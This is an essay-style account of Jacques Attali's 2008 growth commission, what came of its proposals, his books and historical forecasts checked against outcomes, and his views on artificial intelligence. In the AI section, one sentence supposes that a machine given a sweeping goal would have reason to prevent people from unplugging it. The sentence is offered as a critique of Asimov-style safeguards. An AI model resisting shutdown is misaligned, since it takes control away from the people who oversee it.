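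Attali's 42 colleagues included the economist Philippe Aghion, the former European commissioner Mario Monti, the heads of Nestlé, Areva and Crédit Agricole, the neurologist Boris Cyrulnik and the novelist Erik Orsenna. While the group was still working, Attali told deputies that it contained economists, business leaders, trade unionists and foreigners, according to an Assemblée nationale record. The official list has many business leaders but only one former head of a trade union confederation, Jean Kaspar.

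The Commission pour la libération de la croissance française had about four months. According to its *Executive Summary*, members took evidence from hundreds of citizens and professionals and compared French practice with that of other countries. *Le rapport de la commission Attali sera centré autour de vingt mesures* (Les Echos, 2008) reported that they spent the first weekend of January finishing the text. Attali delivered it to Sarkozy on 23 January 2008.

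The commission's report contained 316 proposals, 20 of them labelled "fundamental". The commission called the proposals "decisions", although only the government and parliament could adopt them. The best known would open regulated professions, shops, hotels and cinemas to competition. Others would let more shops trade on Sundays, let employers and employees end a contract by agreement, and leave most questions about work, including hours, to negotiation between employers and unions. The commission also wanted to abolish the *départements*, the middle level of local government, within ten years and to cut public spending by 1% of GDP a year for five years.

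Under an equally ambitious timetable, the government was to approve all the proposals by April 2008 and carry out most of them by June 2009. By the end of 2012, unemployment was to fall from 7.9% to 5% and public debt to 55% of GDP, provided that the world economy did not get worse. It got much worse within months, and at the end of 2012 unemployment was about 10% and debt about 90% of GDP. Because the condition had failed, these figures are very weak evidence about the proposals.

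### What happened to the taxis

The taxi proposal shows why opening up a protected trade is hard even when most customers would gain. Paris had roughly 16,000 taxis, too few at busy times, because the authorities limited the number of licences. New drivers usually bought a licence from a retiring driver for well over €100,000 and counted on selling it to pay for their own retirement. The commission wanted many more licences and fewer restrictions on cars booked in advance, so a driver who had just borrowed to buy a licence could lose most of its value.

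Deputies questioned Attali about his proposals on 29 January 2008, as the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 49* (2008) records. The next day taxi drivers blocked roads in Paris and other cities. The government quickly promised not to deregulate the trade. In May it agreed with the drivers' organisations to raise the number of taxis in Paris to 20,000 by 2012, but it missed that target.

Competition came instead from chauffeur-driven cars booked in advance, which a 2009 law on tourism made easier to operate. Uber began using that category in Paris at the end of 2011. Taxi drivers then faced the competitors they had feared in 2008, without compensation. Under a 2014 law, new taxi licences are free and their holders cannot sell them. This resembles what the commission wanted, but it came six years later, after much more protest.

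### Counting the adopted proposals

Some of the other proposals quickly became law. A law of June 2008 allowed employers and employees to end a contract by agreement. The Law on the Modernisation of the Economy, of 4 August 2008, created a stronger competition authority, eased the rules on opening shops and introduced a simple status for self-employed people. It also limited the time companies could take to pay their suppliers, normally to 60 days, although the commission had asked for one month. Another law that month gave companies more room to negotiate working hours while keeping the 35-hour legal week. In August 2009 parliament allowed more Sunday trading in tourist areas and some large cities.

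In *Rapport d'information*, a draft review by a conservative and a Socialist deputy, Giscard d'Estaing and Gaubert (2010) found that 191 of the report's 321 proposals, about 60%, had led to at least one measure. For 134 proposals, or 42% of the total, the measures included legislation. The deputies counted 321 proposals rather than 316 because they added some goals that the commission had not numbered. For the first part of the report, on education, research and new industries, their figure was 66%. The Commission pour la libération de la croissance française's *Bilan de mise en œuvre de la 1ère partie du rapport* (2010) put the same part at 68%.

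A month later, though, the Commission pour la libération de la croissance française broke down the total in a working paper, apparently also on that part. It said the government had carried out about 20% of the proposals in the spirit of the report and another 40% partially.

The numbers differ mainly because of what counts as adoption. The two deputies counted a proposal as adopted if any measure dealt with it, even a bill that only one chamber had passed or a power that ministers had never used. They also included measures the government had taken before January 2008, such as the 2007 law on the autonomy of universities. These choices raise their figure, while their limited knowledge of regulations and administrative decisions lowers it. They warned readers to treat the result as an order of magnitude. The 60% figure is a fair estimate of how often the government did something on a subject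 that Attali's commission had raised, but 20% is much closer to how often it did what the commission had asked.

The results were similar for the 20 fundamental proposals. The deputies judged that the government had carried out three in full: new rules on which unions can represent workers, incentives to work past the usual retirement age, and the ending of employment contracts by mutual agreement. It had begun 14 others and done nothing on three, including the spending cuts.

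These counts stop in 2010, and several proposals that the deputies listed as rejected or blocked were adopted later. Parliament introduced class actions in 2014. Since 2015 better-off families have received smaller child benefits, and since 2019 employers have deducted income tax from wages. These ideas were old and had other supporters, so the credit is not Attali's alone. The proposal to abolish the *départements* has not been carried out.

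### Objections from both sides

Trade unions and much of the left regarded the report as a programme of deregulation, written largely by people who would not have to live with its effects. The membership list and the proposals on shops and employment contracts give this view some support. The commission replied that its members had agreed unanimously despite holding different political opinions, and that some proposals also appeared in the opposition's plans. This reply has some merit, since the report called for neighbourhood policing, which Sarkozy's government had turned against, and for a charge on internet providers to pay authors. When deputies from several parties tried to introduce class actions, the government blocked the attempt.

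Critics on the right usually objected to particular proposals. Deputies from Sarkozy's party, the UMP, refused from the outset to consider means-testing family benefits, which the commission expected to save €2 billion. The government preferred to keep the *départements* and have them share elected councillors with the regions, and the National Assembly rejected a limit on the number of ministers. The commission's general answer was that its proposals formed a coherent whole and should be adopted quickly, and faster still if the economy worsened.

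That answer doesn't work well for public spending. In 2009 the government was borrowing to support demand, and cutting spending by 1% of GDP at the same time would have deepened the recession. The answer works better for competition policy, which costs the state little and which a recession gives no obvious reason to delay. The Commission pour la libération de la croissance française's *Bilan de la mise en œuvre du premier rapport* (2010) concluded that the effects of the government's measures were largely impossible to judge after two years, a more modest position than either side's.

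In February 2010 Sarkozy recalled the Commission pour la libération de la croissance française, with a few new members, to propose further reforms and ways to reduce public spending. Its second report, *Une ambition pour dix ans*, came out in October. While the first report had been mostly about growth, this one set out a ten-year strategy that started with the urgent tasks of reducing debt and raising employment, followed by longer-term work on education and the environment.

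### Macron and the positive economy

Emmanuel Macron was the commission's deputy rapporteur, one of the officials who organised its work and drafting. The 2007 decree lists him as a finance inspector, a member of another of the *grands corps*, though some accounts describe him as already a banker at Rothschild. He had moved to Rothschild by March 2010, when a new decree made him a full member of the commission.

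People often credit Attali with launching Macron's political career. At a dinner in late 2010, he formally introduced Macron to François Hollande, who had been Attali's assistant at the Élysée. But Macron and Hollande had already met in 2006 through Hollande's friend Jean-Pierre Jouyet. Attali probably helped Macron most by giving him, as a 29-year-old official, four months among company heads and well-known economists. Hollande became president in May 2012 and made Macron deputy secretary general of the Élysée, then economy minister in August 2014.

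The law that Macron steered through parliament in 2015 covered several of the commission's subjects. It let shops open on more Sundays, made it easier for notaries to set up practices, and opened long-distance coach travel to competition. Opponents raised the old objections again. Notaries and lawyers marched against the bill, and Martine Aubry, the Socialist who had introduced the 35-hour week, opposed more Sunday work. The government was unsure that its own deputies would support the bill, so it used a constitutional procedure that passes a bill without a vote unless the Assembly brings the government down.

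Hollande had meanwhile asked Attali for another report, on the "positive economy", his term for an economy run in the interest of future generations. In 2013 Attali's group proposed 44 reforms to move France towards one. One reform would have changed how the civil code defined a company. The code, which dates from Napoleon's time, treated a company as an arrangement for the benefit of its shareholders. Under the new wording, managers would also have had to respect the general economic, social and environmental interest.

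Macron's ministry included a similar clause in an early draft of the 2015 law but removed it after employers objected. A weaker version passed in 2019, when Macron was president. It requires companies to consider the social and environmental effects of their activity, though the government took that wording from a 2018 report by the former union leader Nicole Notat and the Michelin chief executive Jean-Dominique Senard.

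## Books, columns and forecasts, 1972–2026

Attali has published more than a book a year since the early 1970s. His website's *Biography* gives a total of 86 books, over 30 of them about the future, with sales of more than 10 million copies and translations into 22 languages. That total seems to date from 2023 and is probably now too low. He has since edited a collection, *France 2040* (2025), with a preface by the sociologist Edgar Morin, and published *Danser près de la porte* (2025), which, according to its subtitle, contains secrets for living better in a chaotic world. Reissues make his books harder to count. For example, *Histoires et avenirs de l'éducation* (2025) is the paperback of a 2022 book.

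He began with economic theory in *Analyse économique de la vie politique* and *L'Anti-économique* (1974, with Marc Guillaume), which attacks textbook economics. He has written biographies of the banker Siegmund Warburg, Pascal, Marx, Gandhi and Diderot. His memoirs include *Verbatim*, *Europe(s)* and *C'était François Mitterrand* (2005). He has also written novels, including some recent detective stories. His most typical books are long histories of one subject, such as time, property, nomads or the sea, that end with the subject's future. Some have a wider scope, such as *Le monde, modes d'emploi* (2023), which is meant to explain everything people should know about how the world works and where it is going.

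Attali wrote a column in the weekly magazine *L'Express* for about twenty years from the late 1990s. He now writes for two financial newspapers, *Les Echos* in France and *Nikkei* in Japan. Project Syndicate, which distributes opinion articles worldwide, supplies other columns of his to newspapers such as *Arab News*.

### Music as a forecast

Attali's way of inferring the future from long histories first took shape in *Bruits* (1977), published in English as *Noise* in 1985. He argued that changes in how people make, sell and hear music precede and foreshadow changes in the rest of the economy. Musicians can try out new arrangements faster than manufacturers can, because they work with sound rather than with factories and machines. Marxists had usually treated art, including music, as a result of how people produced goods. In a foreword to the translation, the American critic Fredric Jameson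 identified Attali's reversal of this view as the book's original idea.

Attali divided the history of music into four stages:

- **Sacrificing**, before about 1500. Music existed only in memory and was part of festivals and rituals. It stood for order, against a "noise" that Attali associated with violence and death.
- **Representing**, from about 1500 to 1900. Publishers sold printed scores, and specialists performed for paying audiences who sat in silence. Music became a commodity.
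- **Repeating**, since about 1900. Recordings became the main source of income, and concerts turned into imitations of them. People bought more records than they had time to hear, and Attali thought this stockpiling took away music's social and political power.
- **Composing**, still to come. People would make music for their own pleasure rather than for sale.

The dates are a problem for Attali's theory. Printers and textile mills were making identical copies long before the gramophone, so recorded music can hardly have been an early sign of mass production. File-sharing supports him better, because it hurt record companies from around 1999, years before it seriously hurt film studios. Songs were affected first because their files were small, which is close to his point that the material of music is light. But that gives no reason to expect music to lead in changes unrelated to copying.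 Admirers have read his "composing" stage as a prediction of home recording and online video, but he described it so loosely that many outcomes would fit it.

### Nine cities and three "waves"

In *Lignes d'horizon* (1990), Attali applied the approach to world trade. He expected the United States to lose its leading position as economic power moved towards Japan and Europe, and he imagined rich "nomads" who would carry their work and entertainment in portable devices. Such devices did arrive, but Japan's share prices had begun to collapse by the time the book came out, and a long stagnation followed. Attali returned to the subject in *Une brève histoire de l'avenir* (2006), translated as *A Brief History of the Future*, and put the centre of the world economy in California.

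According to that book, capitalism has had nine successive "cores" since about 1200, each with its own technology.

| Core | Period | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Bruges | 1200–1350 | Stern rudder |
| Venice | 1350–1500 | Caravel, a light sailing ship |
| Antwerp | 1500–1560 | Printing |
| Genoa | 1560–1620 | Accounting |
| Amsterdam | 1620–1788 | Fluyt, a cheap cargo ship |
| London | 1788–1890 | Steam engine |
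| Boston | 1890–1929 | Piston engine |
| New York | 1929–1980 | Electric motor |
| Los Angeles | since 1980 | Microchip |

A city becomes the core when people there learn to turn a service into an industrial product, as when the washing machine replaced the laundress. Nearby regions share in the profits, and the rest of the world forms a periphery.

Attali expected both the ninth core and American dominance to fail by about 2035. Nine powers would then share the lead for a time in place of a tenth city: the United States, Brazil, Mexico, China, India, Russia, the European Union, Egypt and Nigeria. Three "waves of the future" would follow.

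Attali's first wave, around 2050, is "hyperempire", a single world market that no state controls. Ageing populations and mass migration loosen people's ties to their countries. Insurance becomes the leading industry because customers want protection that governments no longer give. A small class of "hypernomads" rules some four billion mobile or networked employees, while another 3.5 billion people live in misery. In the second wave, "hyperconflict", the poor revolt, old national and religious quarrels return, and better weapons make the fighting dangerous to the whole species. If humanity survives, the third wave, "hyperdemocracy", arrives around 2060, built on charities, microcredit, responsible companies and new world institutions.

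The third wave, hyperdemocracy, is the weakest part of the forecast because nothing in Attali's eight centuries of merchant cities resembles it. He could extrapolate the first two waves from existing trends in trade and weapons. Richardson (2007), reviewing the French edition, *Une brève histoire de l'avenir*, in *Foresight*, found hyperdemocracy "too providential to be pragmatic". The *South China Morning Post* interpreted it as benevolent world communism, which is an exaggeration, since companies and markets survive in it.

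Hyperdemocracy is perhaps easier to take seriously as a proposal than as a forecast. Attali proposed world government in *Demain, qui gouvernera le monde?* (2011), arguing that markets had become global while law had stayed national, so only a democratic world federation could govern them. He did not show why powerful states would agree to join one.

### Laws of history

Critics have mostly objected to Attali's confidence in his method. In the introduction to *A Brief History of the Future*, he said he would show "that history obeys laws that allow us to make predictions and channel its course". Elhefnawy (2010), who quotes this in a review of the book, thought many readers would find it arrogant, but added that such claims were hardly exceptional, only less humble than intellectual fashion now requires. Bates (2010) noted that Attali seems to treat history as an agent, as when he writes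 that it will "drive the integration of collective intelligences into a universal intelligence". Publishers Weekly called the book a "clunky futurist fantasy".

Attali draws his law from only nine cases, which he chose knowing how history had turned out. Most of the sequence follows the historian Fernand Braudel, who had already traced the centre of the European economy from Venice through Antwerp, Genoa, Amsterdam and London to New York. Some of the technologies Attali matches to these cities fit badly. He pairs Venice with the caravel, which the Portuguese developed. He pairs Genoa with accounting, but its officials were using double-entry accounts by 1340, more than two centuries before accounting supposedly made the city dominant.

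Richardson admired Attali's command of statistics but noted that the book gives no sources for them. He also found a contradiction in its forecasts for the United States. Attali predicts that the country is doomed to decline like earlier empires, but also that in 2040 it will have 420 million people and still lead the insurance industry.

Attali generally defends forecasting by arguing that thinking about the future is necessary even when it is uncertain. The publisher's summary of *France 2040* likewise says that the only way to tame uncertainty is to work through different long-term scenarios. In a 2026 column on seven threats, he complained that people who warn of dangers are called pessimists or Cassandras and lose credibility.

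This is a good defence of scenarios but not of laws. A scenario describes what might happen under certain conditions, whereas *A Brief History of the Future* gives one sequence with dates. The promise to "channel" history also makes the darker forecasts hard to test, because if a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the reason may be that people listened to Attali.

### Forecasts that have come due

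According to the Kirkus review of *A Brief History of the Future*, Attali updated the English edition after the American banking crisis, which makes it a poor basis for testing the book. Richardson's review of the original is more useful because it came out in July 2007 and lists many of the figures.

Attali's most accurate forecasts were about China. He expected it to overtake Japan by 2015 and to be the world's second-largest economy in 2025, with about 15% of world output. China passed Japan in 2010, and its share in 2025 was about 17%. It grew faster than he expected, since he forecast a share of only 7% in 2015 and the actual share was about twice that. He also expected China still to have an external surplus in 2025. *La Chine dans tous ses états* (Sautede, 2026) reports a trade surplus of $1,200 billion that year, the largest in history, and Institut Montaigne's *Chine 2035* gives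 $1,000 billion for 2024. Attali's forecast of an annual income of $6,000 per person roughly matches what households had to spend per person, but output per person was above $13,000.

He did much worse on ageing, which is usually easier to predict. He expected average life expectancy in developed countries to pass 90 by 2025, but it was about 81. He expected the United States to have more than 10 million people over 85, but it had fewer than 7 million. His strangest forecast was that 45% of Japan's population would be over 65. The real share was just under 30%, about what Japan's official forecasters had projected. Everyone who would be over 65 in 2025 was already in their mid-forties or older when Attali wrote, so 45% was never plausible. Attali, or Richardson in summarising him, may have confused the share of old people in the population with the ratio of old people to people of working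 age.

The more dramatic forecasts are harder to judge. Time's *A Brief History of the Future* (2009) summarised the book as predicting, by 2025, pirates who blow themselves up in European cities, wars over drinking water and a conflict between Islam and Christianity worse than the Second World War. No such world war happened, but Attali places general conflict decades later, after the hyperempire, so the magazine may have combined several dates. Suicide bombers did attack Paris, Brussels and Manchester between 2015 and 2017, but this was a weak prediction because they had already attacked London in 2005, before the book appeared.

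Two of Attali's major predictions are still unresolved. He expected China's economy to overtake America's by 2040, but measured in dollars it has shrunk relative to America's since 2021. According to Richardson, he also expected economic growth to produce a middle class by about 2035 that would replace dictatorships with parliamentary democracy, especially in China and Muslim countries. China has since developed a middle class but is still a one-party state.

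In November 2026, Attali said that debt and the limits set by constitutional, European and international law would prevent any candidate in the 2027 French presidential election from carrying out their programme, as Traoré (2026) reported in *Jacques Attali explique pourquoi le futur président ne pourra pas tenir ses promesses*. This forecast, his newest on politics, is nearly certain to prove right, because hardly any president carries out a whole programme. Voters will be able to check his more specific suggestion that the winner might quickly order a review of the public finances and use it to justify dropping promises.

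### Artificial intelligence

In 2017 Attali gave an interview to *Campus*, the University of Geneva's magazine, published as *La machine reste à des années-lumière du cerveau humain*. He reserved the term "artificial intelligence" for software that teaches itself, such as the programs that drive cars, translate or play Go. He thought the risks were real but overestimated, and worried that they would distract people from inequality and climate change. He expected many repetitive tasks to disappear and considered this mostly an opportunity, provided that governments managed education and working time well. He also wanted Europe to copy DARPA, the American military research agency, though in the 1980s he had preferred a civilian answer to American military research, Eureka.

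Attali proposed two safeguards. Engineers could build in rules like those of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose robots may not harm people and must obey them. People must also always be able to unplug the system, because a machine might decide that serving humanity required destroying nature. But Asimov's stories are largely about how such rules go wrong, and a machine with such a goal would have a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. Attali recognised that hardly anyone was in a position to set the rules. He suggested adding them to an international charter and having some kind of international police enforce them, which would be a small version of his proposed world government.

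He based his reassurance on a comparison with the brain. Artificial intelligence, he said, had the computing power of a few thousand neurons, while the brain had a billion (the actual number is about 86 billion). He also said that machines were confined to cause and effect, whereas people used intuition and constantly anticipated what would come next, so machines were "light-years" away in work that required anticipation. The point about causes was odd even then, since researchers more often complained that these systems found correlations without understanding causes.

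Nine years later, the comparison no longer holds for much intellectual work. AI now writes most of the code at the large AI companies. METR, which measures AI capabilities, estimated in January 2026 that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every four months since 2023. Evaluators now use tasks that take a person more than 40 hours to distinguish between the best systems. A programming job of that length requires anticipating how one change will affect the rest of the program. Attali's claim holds up better for physical work, where machines still struggle with ordinary household jobs.

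In two undated texts on his website, Attali worries more about who will control the technology. In an essay on art, he calls the dangers to jobs, personal data and identity real. He writes that software might learn people's tastes well enough to choose their art, studies and partners, and perhaps one day their politics. People could ignore the advice, but only by giving up society's protection. Returning to the idea behind *Noise*, he treats art as an early sign of what a technology will do, and argues that a technology is not harmful in itself if artists can use it to express themselves.

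In the other text, Attali compares AI to a hammer, which can build or destroy. He would judge each use by whether it serves the "economy of life", such as health, education, water management and democracy, or the "economy of death", such as oil extraction and addictive drugs, food and games. He thinks independent bodies should decide this, rather than technologists, their employers or financial markets. The test works well enough for a program with one purpose, but it is harder to apply to a general system that can help one customer design a medicine and another an addictive drug. Attali fears the combination of AI with machines that make new molecules.

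He also writes there that AI will never predict major disruptions because it works from data about the past. That objection, if sound, applies equally to his own method of predicting the 21st century from the history of Bruges and Venice.

His recent columns deal more with democracy and work. In *The Geopolitical Significance of Historical Precedent* (2025), Attali warned that civilisations can collapse even when they have everything they need to succeed. He was more hopeful in *The Authoritarian Illusion* (2026), pointing out that people have said liberal democracy was dying at almost every turning point for 150 years and that it keeps coming back. After American courts found Meta and YouTube liable for deliberately addicting young users, he wrote *The battle for human attention is becoming a battle for democracy*. In another 2026 column, he wrote that new technologies were cutting people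 off from reality and from work.

The newest column, *Avec un milliard de robots humanoïdes en service en 2030*, appeared on 4 December 2026. Attali now expects that by 2050 robots with artificial intelligence will be able to do at least two-thirds of what people can do today. Farmers, shopkeepers, bankers, accountants, lawyers and interpreters could lose some or all of their work to machines. New jobs would go to engineers, carers and experts who spot faint signals and choose strategies. The rich would still travel and have human servants, while everyone else would make do with virtual versions.

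Attali has changed his view mainly about what machines can do. In 2017 he expected them to take over repetitive tasks, and now he expects them to take over whole professions as well. He has also become gloomier about who will benefit. He has held throughout that the technology can serve good or bad ends and that the choice should be political. So far the effect on employment is smaller than the column might suggest. Atlantico's *IA et emploi* (2026) reported in September that companies were adopting AI quickly but had made few job cuts as a result, and that the larger upheaval might come later, with robots.

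The column's most precise forecast is almost certainly wrong. Attali writes that a billion humanoid robots will be in service from 2030, 90% of them in industry and commerce, with 300 million in China and 80 million in the United States. In 2025 Morgan Stanley published nearly identical figures, but for 2050. Attali seems to have made the date twenty years earlier. To meet the 2030 date, manufacturers would have to build about 250 million humanoids a year, more than twice the number of cars the world now makes.
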